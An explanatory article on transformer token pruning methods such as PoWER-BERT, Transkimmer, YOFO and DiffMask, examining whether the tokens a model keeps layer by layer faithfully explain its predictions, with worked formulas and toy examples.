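# Do the tokens a transformer drops layer by layer explain its predictions?

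## What token pruning is and what a faithful explanation requires

Researchers developed token pruning to reduce the computation a transformer needs. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Ordinarily every word passes through every layer, but a model that prunes discards some words along the way, so only the rest reach the top. The remaining words are often the ones a person would consider important, and some researchers have offered them as an explanation of the model's output. Whether that explanation is true depends on how the network computes.

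### One film review, twelve layers

A transformer processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns every token into a vector and sends the vectors through a series of layers. The base version of BERT, the 2018 Google model used in most of the founding experiments, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Inside each layer, self-attention updates every position with a weighted average of information from all the positions, so a hidden state soon reflects other words as well as its own. BERT also places a token called CLS, which stands for no word, in front of the text. The classifier uses only the last hidden state of CLS to make its prediction.

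*PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) ran twelve-token film reviews through BERT and dropped positions on a fixed schedule, leaving seven after the first layer, four after the fifth and two after the ninth. (In the paper's text, two positions are removed at the fifth layer, but the printed schedule requires three.) Here is that schedule applied to an invented review, with an invented but typical choice of which positions are dropped at each step.

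| Stage | Positions left | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 12 | CLS the plot is thin , but the two leads shine . |
| Layers 1–4 | 7 | CLS plot thin but two leads shine |
| Layers 5–8 | 4 | CLS thin leads shine |
| Layers 9–12 | 2 | CLS shine |

The model predicts "positive", and the one word left is "shine". In the two real reviews that Goyal and colleagues show, the first layer likewise discarded stop words and punctuation, and later layers discarded words that seemed more relevant to the sentiment. Each layer drops words after its self-attention step, so even "the" can affect its neighbours once before it is removed. This is how token pruning, which removes hidden states between layers, differs from input deletion, which removes a word before any layer processes it.

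*Transkimmer* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives another real example, a review complaining that "the movie lacks both thrills and humor". The model dropped articles and apostrophes at the start and kept a few key words longest, but no word passed through all twelve layers; only the CLS token did. A list of the words this model kept therefore depends on which layer the reader chooses.

Researchers developed token pruning to reduce computation. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input's length (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021, *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*). On one dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, plain BERT processes 256 vectors in each of 12 layers, or 3,072 per input. Goyal and colleagues reduced this to 868, which made the model 3.4 times faster and lowered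 accuracy from 68.1% to 67.4%. Some reported savings are less impressive than they look because systems pad short texts with empty tokens, which any pruner can remove. Guan and colleagues report an average speedup of 10.97 times with padding and 2.81 times without.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, study models that take both images and text as input. The tokens worth dropping in these models are image patches, and the purpose of dropping them is still speed.

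The field's vocabulary makes it easy to treat a method for saving computation as an explanation of the model's predictions. Kim and colleagues describe their method as removing "unimportant tokens", and they give each token an "importance score", which is the average attention it receives from the others. This score ranks the tokens, but it may or may not track what each one contributed to the prediction.

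### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the problem case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

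They therefore argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A person asked whether "shine" is a good reason to call the review positive will answer based on the review, not on how the model processed it.

They add a thought experiment that also applies to pruning. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations tell them when to trust the model, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. A pruner that drops commas first and keeps nouns and adjectives longest produces the nice-looking pattern every time. *Towards Lossless Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval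 Models* (2025), which concerns the vectors that a search system stores for each document, illustrates the appeal of this pattern. It examines one pruned passage, finds mostly the important nouns and verbs left, and calls this "consistent with human intuition". That consistency makes the kept tokens plausible as an explanation but doesn't show that they are a faithful one.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that explanations of this general kind, which score the importance of tokens, are often persuasive but false, and that a given method may do no better than picking tokens at random.

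Token pruning still has to be tested for faithfulness, even though the selection happens inside the model as part of its computation, while other methods explain the prediction afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers once thought attention weights were inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree, according to how far one can trust an explanation for a given model, task or group of inputs, because any explanation simplifies and will diverge from what the model did for some input.

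### Two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets on which people have marked the evidence, turned part of this into arithmetic. Call the tokens offered as the reason for a prediction the rationale, $r$. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ when it reads the whole input $x$, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input with the rationale taken out. Then

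$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when we remove the rationale. Low sufficiency is also good, because that score measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the rationale.

In the invented review, again with invented probabilities, the model gives "positive" 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 with "shine" deleted, and 0.97 on "shine" alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. A negative sufficiency is valid and counts as a good result, because "shine" alone gives a higher probability than the full text. But since removing the other words raised the probability, something among them, presumably "thin", was holding it down. Sufficiency can therefore be excellent even when the discarded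 words influenced the output.

DeYoung and colleagues tested tokens chosen on movie reviews by LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Averaged over rationales of several lengths, LIME's tokens scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while randomly chosen tokens scored 0.058 and 0.330. The LIME scores would be hard to interpret without this random baseline. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two measures to models newer than BERT, five language models with four to eight billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues stress a known weakness of both measures, which is that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A fall in confidence may then reflect the strangeness of the input as much as the loss of the word.

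Both scores delete words from the input, so the model reads only "shine" from the first layer on. Goyal and colleagues use "sufficient" in a different sense. When they write that the retained vectors are "sufficient for correct prediction", they mean hidden states late in the network, and their stated reason is that information from the discarded words has by then diffused into the retained vectors. The vector at "shine" after the ninth layer may well carry traces of "thin" and "but", which the word "shine" alone does not. A correct prediction from a pruned model therefore shows that the surviving vectors suffice, but whether the surviving words would suffice has to be tested separately.

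### Three claims that get run together

"The model kept these tokens, so they explain the prediction" can mean at least three things.

Calling the kept tokens a faithful explanation can mean that the dropped tokens had no influence on the prediction (the no-influence claim). Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Forward Once*, describe a family of older designs that aim for this. One network selects words and a second predicts from those words alone. The unselected text cannot contribute because the predictor never receives it, a guarantee the literature calls "certification of exclusion", although the choice of words may itself pass information along. Jiang and colleagues' own system, a pruned BERT whose kept tokens serve as the rationale, lacks this guarantee because, they say, it relies on the full text to predict. They require only that a rationale be enough to support the prediction,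 not that it generate the prediction.

If the dropped tokens had no influence on the output, then the kept tokens are enough to reach the same output, which is the sufficiency claim. The reverse does not hold, and *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A model must say whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "yes" is a single 8. Yet the model was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and all the 1s. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of inferring that the model made no use of a token because removing it doesn't change the output.

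The sufficiency claim can also be true but tell us little. If many other selections would also preserve the answer, there is little reason to single out the tokens in this one. Goyal and colleagues compared their attention-based selection with one that kept the same randomly chosen positions for every input. On reviews longer than sixteen tokens, where pruning had to remove actual text, their selection reached 87.4% accuracy, four points above the 83.4% for random positions. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in image-reading models. On several common benchmarks, under most settings, more than 80% of the questions that the full model answered correctly stayed correct in at least eight of ten rounds of random pruning. For those questions, a correct answer after pruning is very weak evidence that the pruner found the patches that mattered.

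The order claim holds that the layer at which a token disappears shows when the model finished using it. Jiang and colleagues say that their system deletes tokens "once the model has gathered sufficient information from them". De Cao and colleagues interpret depth similarly, but their method does not alter the model. In their example, a 24-layer model was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and it needed 13 to 16 layers before its hidden states showed that the name of the team's hotel was irrelevant.

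The order claim is hard to reconcile with the no-influence claim, because a token from which the model has gathered information has influenced the model. Anyone who explains early dropping by saying that the model had already gathered the information it needed from those words cannot also claim that the dropped words did not matter.

The order claim has a further problem because people set much of the timing. In the twelve-token reviews, the schedule did not allow any token to be dropped between the second layer and the fourth. Jiang and colleagues choose by hand how many layers process the full text, and by default the number of tokens then falls in one sharp step. Guan and colleagues let the model learn the timing but penalize it for every token it keeps, so the layer at which a word is dropped reflects that penalty as well as any remaining need for the word. Split words are another difficulty.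 In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the model dropped one piece of "Francia" at layer 4 and the other at layer 6, and it is not obvious what it would mean to have finished with half of a name two layers before the other half.

### Which model is being explained

All three claims are about "the model", but pruning usually produces a second model. Goyal and colleagues fine-tune BERT on the task, learn how many positions each layer can drop, and then retrain the network with pruning in place. The retrained network makes the predictions. Guan and colleagues train the pruner and the network together, and observe that the hidden states come to carry features that help decide which tokens to drop, a role that hidden states don't have in the ordinary model.

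The tokens a pruned model keeps are at least relevant to someone who deploys that model. But someone who wants to know why an ordinary BERT called the review positive would be examining a substitute for it. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to faithfulness tests that retrain the network after masking tokens, because the retrained network is no longer the model of interest.

A pruned model can be about as accurate as the original and still behave differently. When Li and colleagues kept a fifth of the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, without retraining it, accuracy lost 8.85% from right answers turning wrong and gained 7.76% from wrong answers turning right, so it hardly changed overall. Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers rather than tokens, and found that the faithfulness scores of standard explanation methods could shift considerably even when accuracy held steady.

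Other methods leave the original model unchanged. De Cao and colleagues freeze the trained model and train a small separate network to mask as many tokens as it can while keeping the output close to the original's. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) uses a simpler method for image classifiers. After training, it keeps a random tenth of the image patches, repeats this a thousand times, and scores each patch by how much more probable the original prediction is, on average, when that patch is kept. Both methods use the unpruned model's output as the standard. Guan and colleagues instead train the pruner jointly with the model, using the task's correct labels and a penalty on tokens kept, so the objective doesn't include what the original model would have predicted.

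## How models learn which tokens to drop

A pruner makes a yes-or-no decision about each token, which the usual way of training neural networks cannot adjust. That method computes gradients after each batch of examples. The gradients measure how the loss, a number for the model's error, would change if each weight rose slightly, and training then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a small module gives "thin" a score of 0.60, and the rule is to keep any token above 0.50. Raising the score to 0.61 doesn't change the prediction or the loss, because the token is kept either way. The gradient is therefore zero, and it provides no information about whether keeping "thin" was a good idea. At 0.50 the outcome jumps between dropping and keeping the token, so the gradient does not exist there.

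Actually removing tokens during training makes the problem worse. Guan and colleagues note that the error signal cannot travel back through a removed token, so the module cannot learn that keeping it would have helped. Trying every possible selection is also impractical. The invented twelve-token review already allows 2,048 selections at a single layer, even with CLS always kept. Passages in SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, average 152 tokens, which allows more than $10^{45}$ selections.

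### A coin toss with a gradient

Transkimmer avoids the obstacle with the Gumbel-softmax, a technique from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). The module outputs a probability of keeping the token, $\pi_{\text{keep}}$, and a probability of dropping it, $\pi_{\text{drop}}$. Transkimmer then randomly keeps or drops the token according to these probabilities.

*Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) gives the recipe for the toss. For each option $j$, draw a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise, $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. Add the noise to $\log \pi_j$, and choose the option with the larger total. This odd-looking noise has the property that each option wins exactly as often as its probability requires, so a token with a keep probability of 0.6 stays in 60% of tosses. The benefit is that the randomness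 now enters as a number added to the module's output, and gradients pass through addition without trouble. They still cannot pass through "choose the larger", so the Gumbel-softmax replaces that last step with a smooth one:

$$m_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The two values $m_{\text{keep}}$ and $m_{\text{drop}}$ add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close they come to a clean 1 and 0.

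Take a token with a keep probability of 0.6, and let the noise come out at 0.1 for keeping and 0.8 for dropping. The totals are

$$\text{keep: } \log 0.6 + 0.1 = -0.41 \qquad \text{drop: } \log 0.4 + 0.8 = -0.12$$

and at a temperature of 0.1,

$$m_{\text{keep}} = \frac{e^{-4.1}}{e^{-4.1} + e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.05$$

This sample drops the token, although the module made keeping it more likely than dropping it. But if the module raises the log-odds of keeping the token by a tiny amount, the soft value of 0.05 rises by 0.47 times that amount, and training can use that slope to adjust the module.

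At a temperature of 1, the same draw would give a soft value of 0.43, which is far from the 0 that represents a drop. At 0.01, it would give about $10^{-13}$, which is very close to 0 but leaves almost no gradient. Guan and colleagues use 0.1 in all their experiments. The network acts on the discrete outcome of the toss, here a drop, and uses the soft formula only to estimate the gradient.

During training, the network runs sometimes with a borderline token and sometimes without it. A list of kept tokens does not show how close each decision was.

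### Transkimmer, step by step

Guan and colleagues place a small predictor in front of every layer. Each predictor turns a token's hidden state into the two probabilities, using two linear layers with a normalization step and a simple nonlinear function. Together, the predictors add about 7.9% to the model's parameters and 6.5% to its computation.

There is also a predictor before the first layer. Its only input is the token's embedding, the vector that BERT assigns to a word and its position before any attention. A token dropped at this point never affects any other token, so dropping it amounts to deleting it from the input. In PoWER-BERT, every token goes through attention once before any are dropped, so "dropped at the start" means different things in the two systems.

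During training, Transkimmer keeps every token in place and sets the attention from other tokens to a dropped token to zero. The other tokens then get no information from the dropped token, but the error signal can still reach the predictor that dropped it. Guan and colleagues write that the remaining tokens get the same values as they would if the token were actually removed. That is true only if the remaining attention weights are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a token spreads its attention over three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third is removed, the softmax that produces the weights gives the other two 0.625 and 0.375. The printed formula only sets the third weight to zero, which leaves the others at 0.5 and 0.3.

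Left to itself, such a system would keep everything, because more text rarely hurts accuracy. The skim loss supplies the pressure to drop. It is the share of tokens kept at each layer, averaged over the layers, and a coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight against the ordinary task loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\text{tokens kept at layer } i}{\text{all tokens}}$$

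In a twelve-layer model reading a twelve-token review, keeping one token for one more layer adds 1/144 to the average. Guan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for short film reviews, so the extra layer adds about 0.002 to the penalty. Roughly, the model keeps a token as long as having it at the next layer lowers the task loss by more than that. In a review of 120 tokens, the added penalty per token would be a tenth as large. $\lambda$ also varies by dataset, from 0.1 to 0.8, and is chosen by a search on held-out data. Two words that matter equally to their predictions could therefore be dropped at different layers because one was in a longer text or a different dataset.

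Training would be unstable if the predictors began by choosing at random, because BERT was pre-trained without dropping any tokens. Guan and colleagues therefore initialize each predictor's biases to average +5 for keeping a token and −5 for dropping it. If the rest of the predictor's output is near zero, the probability of keeping a token is about 0.99995, or about one drop in 22,000 decisions. The skim loss then gradually leads the predictors to drop more tokens.

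How early the model drops tokens differs sharply between tasks. On WNLI, a small dataset about what pronouns refer to, it drops over 90% of tokens within the first three layers. Guan and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that it can do this because it ignores the text. BERT, ALBERT (a compressed relative) and several pruned models all score exactly 56.3% on WNLI, as one would expect if each gave the same answer to every question. A model that did so would lose no accuracy by dropping tokens. Guan and colleagues instead present the early dropping as a strategy suited to the task.

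When Transkimmer drops a token, it forwards the token's hidden state unchanged to the final output, alongside the states that went through all the layers. This makes no difference when classifying a film review, because the classifier uses only CLS. In question answering, however, the classifier uses the final state of every token to find where the answer begins and ends. A dropped token misses further processing but still feeds directly into the prediction, so it can't be interpreted as a token the model didn't use.

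### Turning the pruner into a rationale extractor

Jiang and colleagues reuse the predictor and the Gumbel-softmax in their rationale extractor, YOFO (from the paper's title, *You Only Forward Once*). Their aim is to extract rationales rather than to gain speed, so the training objective is different.

At each layer $i$, the predictor gives a mask, a list with a 1 for every token to keep and a 0 for every token to drop. YOFO multiplies the new mask by the one from the layer before:

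$$m_i = \tilde{m}_i \cdot m_{i-1}$$

Once a token receives a mask value of 0, it can never return. The CLS token is always kept. Jiang and colleagues first tried multiplying the hidden states by the mask during training, but this worked extremely badly, which they attribute to disrupted gradients. Their final version masks the attention instead, as Transkimmer does.

In place of a general price on keeping tokens, YOFO has a target share $l_i$ for each layer:

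$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\text{share kept at layer } i - l_i\,\right|$$

By default, the first nine of BERT's twelve layers keep every token, and then the share kept falls to its final value in one step. Jiang and colleagues also define more gradual declines. If the share falls to 13% over three layers, a linear decline keeps 71%, 42% and 13% of the tokens, an exponential one 51%, 26% and 13%, and a logarithmic one 78%, 51% and 13%. In another variant, they fix only the final share and let training determine the shares in earlier layers. The model then drops tokens slowly in the early layers, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end.

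The absolute value in the formula penalizes keeping too few tokens as much as keeping too many, which matters to anyone who reads the kept tokens as an explanation. The beer reviews on which Jiang and colleagues test the system average about 126 tokens, so a 13% target means keeping about 16, whether the verdict depends on one word or thirty. Some of those 16 may be kept only to meet the target. Transkimmer's skim loss sets no such minimum, so each token has to improve the prediction enough to offset the penalty for keeping it.

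Selections made under the quota alone came out fragmented and hard to read. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a contiguity penalty, which counts how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping as one moves along the text:

$$L_{\text{contiguous}} = \frac{1}{N(L-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\left|m_i^{j+1} - m_i^{j}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $L$ the number of tokens. If the quota for the invented review ("the plot is thin , but the two leads shine .") is three tokens, not counting CLS, keeping "thin", "leads" and "shine" takes four switches, while keeping "two leads shine" takes two. The penalty therefore favours "two", which doesn't bear on the film's quality, over "thin", which is a criticism. Jiang and colleagues say they want to keep some insignificant words because people find the resulting phrases easier to understand.

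The training objective is the sum of the task loss, a weighted quota term and a weighted contiguity penalty. Only the task loss depends on what the model does with the tokens. The other two describe how a rationale should look, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they serve plausibility. The architecture helps a little with faithfulness, because the last three layers can attend only to the tokens that were kept. But by then, each of those positions has had nine layers to take in information from the whole text.

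### Learning a mask for a finished model

DiffMask, which De Cao and colleagues use on frozen models, learns only one extra vector and a set of small networks called probes.

The model first reads the full text, and DiffMask records all the hidden states. A separate probe for each layer, plus one for the input embeddings, then votes on every token. A probe sees the token's embedding and its hidden state at that layer, and it votes 1 to keep or 0 to drop. To judge a token on the evidence available up to layer $\ell$, DiffMask multiplies the votes so far:

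$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

As in YOFO, a single 0 is final. But the votes act on the input. DiffMask replaces each rejected token's embedding $x_i$ with a learned vector $b$, the same one at every rejected position,

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

and then runs the whole model again from the first layer. If the output hardly changes, the rejected tokens count as unnecessary. De Cao and colleagues use a learned vector because zeros are not neutral for a network that has never met them.

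A layer number therefore means something different in DiffMask than in a pruner such as Transkimmer. A word that Transkimmer drops at layer 6 has already passed through the earlier layers and may have influenced the other words, whereas a word that DiffMask drops at layer 6 is absent from the entire rerun. In DiffMask, the 6 means that a small probe needed the original model's hidden states up to layer 6 to identify the word as dispensable. De Cao and colleagues use the probe to try to avoid hindsight bias. A search that uses the model's output can discard a token based on information the model did not have at that depth, whereas the probe uses only the model's hidden states.

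The probes also have to be shared across the whole dataset. When De Cao and colleagues optimized masks separately for each sentence, the method learned to mask every hidden state, because the replacement vector could adapt to that sentence.

The training objective is to keep as few tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x} \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[y \,\|\, \hat{y}\big] \le m$$

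The $L_0$ norm $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $z$, which here are the tokens not fully masked. The probes' weights are $\phi$. The outputs before and after masking are $y$ and $\hat{y}$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Nobody can solve such a problem exactly at this scale, so De Cao and colleagues use a standard substitute, which adds the excess divergence to the loss with a multiplier that grows while the divergence is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

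How strict this is depends on the margin $m$. It was 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. Suppose a two-class model gives "positive" 0.90 on the full text and 0.45 after masking. The divergence is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.90}{0.45} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.10}{0.55} \approx 0.45$$

which is within the sentiment limit, even though the predicted label has flipped. The limit by itself does not guarantee that the surviving tokens lead to the same answer, and one has to check the masked predictions, as De Cao and colleagues do.

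The masks raise the same problem as before, since neither counting tokens nor choosing between 0 and 1 has a useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax, also called the Concrete distribution (*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, 2018), would nearly solve this problem, but its soft values never reach zero. A keep value of 0.05 would let through 5% of the token's embedding, which a network may be able to use.

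The Hard Concrete distribution, from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017), fixes this by stretching the soft value past the ends of the scale and then clipping it. Its original use was removing weights from networks. In the form given by *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with the symbols changed to match De Cao and colleagues' paper, one draws $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

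$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s\,(r - l) + l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the probe's output. (De Cao and colleagues' own formula has $l$ and $r$ the wrong way round in the stretching step, which would turn strong keep votes into drops.)

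DiffMask uses $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1$. If the probe is undecided, with $\gamma = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.4$ gives $s = 0.12$. Stretching moves this to −0.06, and clipping makes it exactly 0, so the token is completely gone from the rerun. A draw of $u = 0.6$ gives 0.86, and most of the embedding passes through. The chance that a vote is not zero has a simple formula,

$$P(v \ne 0) = \sigma\big(\gamma - \tau \log(-l/r)\big)$$

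which is 0.58 for the undecided probe and changes smoothly with $\gamma$. Training can therefore lower the expected number of kept tokens by following a gradient. De Cao and colleagues start the probes at a bias of 5, for much the same reason as Transkimmer, which makes the chance about 0.995.

After training, DiffMask scores a token at each depth by multiplying the probabilities that the probes up to that depth keep it. If the first three probes keep a token with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, its score at the third is about 0.17. DiffMask therefore gives every token a graded score at every depth, whereas a YOFO rationale only records whether each token was kept.

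The second variant of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of inputs. It replaces some of the states at one layer with a vector learned for that layer, then resumes the computation from there. This tests whether each state is needed at that layer, so the votes of different layers are no longer multiplied. This variant is the closest DiffMask comes to token pruning, though the model being examined was never trained to cope with the replaced states.

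The two variants can give different results for the same token. In De Cao and colleagues' sentiment model, CLS was not needed as an input, but its hidden states were among the most important. A pruner selects hidden states, even though its output is a list of words.

### Attention, rewards and gradients

Other pruners differ mainly in how they score tokens and how they handle the missing gradient. PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning score tokens by attention. *TR-BERT* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, while *AdapLeR* (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022) trains small networks to predict each token's effect on the output.

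| Method | Scoring signal | How it learns to select | Fate of a dropped token | Is the predicting model altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoWER-BERT, Goyal and colleagues | Total attention from all tokens | Soft weights on ranks fix the number kept per layer | Gone from later layers | Yes |
| Learned Token Pruning, Kim and colleagues | Average attention from all tokens | Soft mask around a learned threshold, then hard pruning | Gone from later layers | Yes |
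| TR-BERT, Ye and colleagues | Small network reading hidden states | Reinforcement learning | State goes unchanged to the final output | Yes |
| AdapLeR, Modarressi and colleagues | Small network predicting gradient saliency | Imitates saliency scores; fades tokens out gradually | Gone from later layers | Yes |
| Transkimmer, Guan and colleagues | Small network reading hidden states | Gumbel-softmax and skim loss | State goes unchanged to the final output | Yes |
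| YOFO, Jiang and colleagues | Small network reading hidden states | Gumbel-softmax, quota per layer, contiguity penalty | Gone from later layers | Yes |
| DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues | Probes reading a finished model's hidden states | Hard Concrete masks with a limit on change in the output | A learned vector takes its place, and the model reruns | No |

PoWER-BERT never learns which tokens to drop. It adds up the attention that a token $w$ receives from every token $w'$ in every attention head $h$ (a layer has twelve heads, each with its own attention weights),

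$$\text{Sig}(w) = \sum_h \sum_{w'} A_h[w', w]$$

and keeps the highest scorers. What it learns is how many to keep. During a preliminary stage, all tokens stay, but each rank in the order of scores gets an adjustable weight, so the model can learn that, say, the fortieth-ranked token at layer 5 contributes little, whichever word that happens to be.

Goyal and colleagues tested the score by removing one token at a single layer of an unpruned BERT and measuring how well the predictions still agreed with the original ones. Removing a high-scoring token changed the predictions more than removing a low-scoring one, and the differences shrank in later layers. This is evidence that attention tracks influence, but padding weakens it. They ranked 128 positions per input on a dataset of film reviews that average 25 tokens, according to Guan and colleagues, so most of the low-ranked positions must have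 been padding, which any sensible score would put last.

Ye and colleagues tested attention under harder conditions. They let all tokens pass through the first four layers, kept only 10% for the remaining layers, and used the early hidden states of the dropped tokens for the prediction. They compared attention with a score that estimates how much the loss would rise if a token's layer-9 state were replaced by its layer-4 state. Choosing tokens by this score instead of attention raised F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) by 31.8 points on SQuAD 2.0 and accuracy by 9.5 points on long film reviews. The loss-based score has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the model's loss, which is not available when the model processes a new text. Still, the result shows that attention misses much of what matters to the output when few tokens can be kept.

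Learned Token Pruning still uses the attention score, but it replaces the fixed number of tokens kept with a threshold $\theta$ at each layer, so the number can vary with the text. Kim and colleagues train the threshold through a soft mask, $\sigma((s - \theta)/T)$, where $s$ is the token's score and $T$ is a temperature. Only tokens with scores near the threshold produce a noticeable gradient, so they determine its final value.

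After training with soft masks, Kim and colleagues fix the thresholds and train the network with tokens actually removed, and PoWER-BERT also ends with a round of retraining. Guan and colleagues object that soft masks create a mismatch because real removal happens only after training. For these two systems, the objection applies only to the thresholds and schedules, which are chosen while every token is still partly present.

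TR-BERT accepts the yes-or-no decision as it is and learns by trial and error. Before the second and sixth layers, a small network chooses to select or skip each token. The reward for a complete set of choices is

$$R = \log \Pr(\text{correct label}) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of tokens selected})$$

For each input, the system samples eight sets of choices and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Every choice in a set shares the same reward, so if a set that skips both "the" and "thin" does well, both skips become more likely, even if only one helped. Ye and colleagues found that training had difficulty converging, so during warm-up they had the system imitate selections based on their loss-based score, for 20% of the steps in question answering and 50% in classification. De Cao and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried reinforcement learning on their masking problem.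 Reinforcement learning found the smallest sufficient set of words for 9% of short sentences, compared with 33% for the Hard Concrete relaxation.

In its last stage, TR-BERT trains the selector and the network together. It also trains the pruned model to reproduce the outputs of the original fine-tuned model, a technique called knowledge distillation. Unlike Transkimmer's objective, this ties the pruned model to the original, but only in its outputs.

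AdapLeR looks like the best candidate for an explanation, because its scores come from an established explanation method. Modarressi and colleagues first fine-tune BERT as usual. They then compute each input token's saliency by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding by the embedding itself and taking the length of the result. They average the saliency over three versions of the fine-tuned model and train a predictor at each layer to reproduce it, since computing gradients at prediction time would take more compute than pruning saves. The predicted scores for a text of $n$ tokens add up to one, and the model drops any token whose score falls below $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a learned number no greater than one. During training, the attention mask fades out low-scoring tokens, more steeply after each pass through the data.

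AdapLeR's saliency scores are only indirectly linked to its predictions. The scores come from ordinary fine-tuned models, while the predictions come from another model, trained with pruning. The scores also rate words as inputs, but AdapLeR uses them to decide which hidden states to drop several layers up.

Modarressi and colleagues also adjust the scores for speed. CLS has low saliency as an input but gathers information through the layers, so they multiply its score by a learned factor. They then rescale all the scores to total one, so a larger share for CLS leaves less for the other tokens. In a twelve-token text with $\eta = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.05. If CLS has 0.6 of the total, the other eleven tokens average 0.036, and most of them will probably be dropped. Training adjusts this factor and also penalizes the number of tokens kept, so a word can fall below the threshold even if its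 own saliency doesn't change.

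## What removing a token at a later layer proves

Every pruner in the table above can drop a word after self-attention has passed some of the word's information to other positions, so a drop at that point does not show that the word had no influence on the prediction.

### "Not good" in two layers

The problem shows up in a model small enough to compute by hand. Its input is CLS and the words "not good". It has two layers and stores one number for each position. Each layer takes the mean of all the numbers present and adds it to every position, a crude form of self-attention with equal weights. The starting values are 0 for CLS, −3 for "not" and 1 for "good". The classifier uses only the final value of CLS and outputs "positive" if it is above zero and "negative" if below.

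In the first layer the mean is −0.67, so the three values become −0.67, −3.67 and 0.33. In the second layer the mean is −1.33, and CLS ends at −2.

If a pruner drops "not" after the first layer, the second layer averages only the remaining values, −0.67 and 0.33. Their mean is −0.17, so CLS ends at about −0.83. If "not" is missing from the start, CLS goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.5.

| Treatment of "not" | CLS after layer 1 | CLS after layer 2 | Prediction |
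|---|---|---|---|
| Kept throughout | −0.67 | −2.00 | negative |
| Dropped after layer 1 | −0.67 | −0.83 | negative |
| Deleted from the input | 0.50 | 1.50 | positive |

Because the model only adds and averages, we can split the final value of CLS exactly into what came from each word:

$$\text{kept throughout: } 1 \cdot (-3) + 1 \cdot 1 = -2$$

$$\text{dropped after layer 1: } \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot (-3) + \tfrac{7}{6} \cdot 1 \approx -0.83$$

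$$\text{deleted from the input: } 0 \cdot (-3) + \tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 1 = 1.5$$

Dropping "not" after the first layer leaves two thirds of its influence, which is enough to decide the answer. The only token kept is "good". Someone who takes the kept tokens as the explanation would conclude that the model called the text negative because of "good", when "good" pushed the answer toward positive. Without "good" in the input, the same pruned model would have ended at −3.

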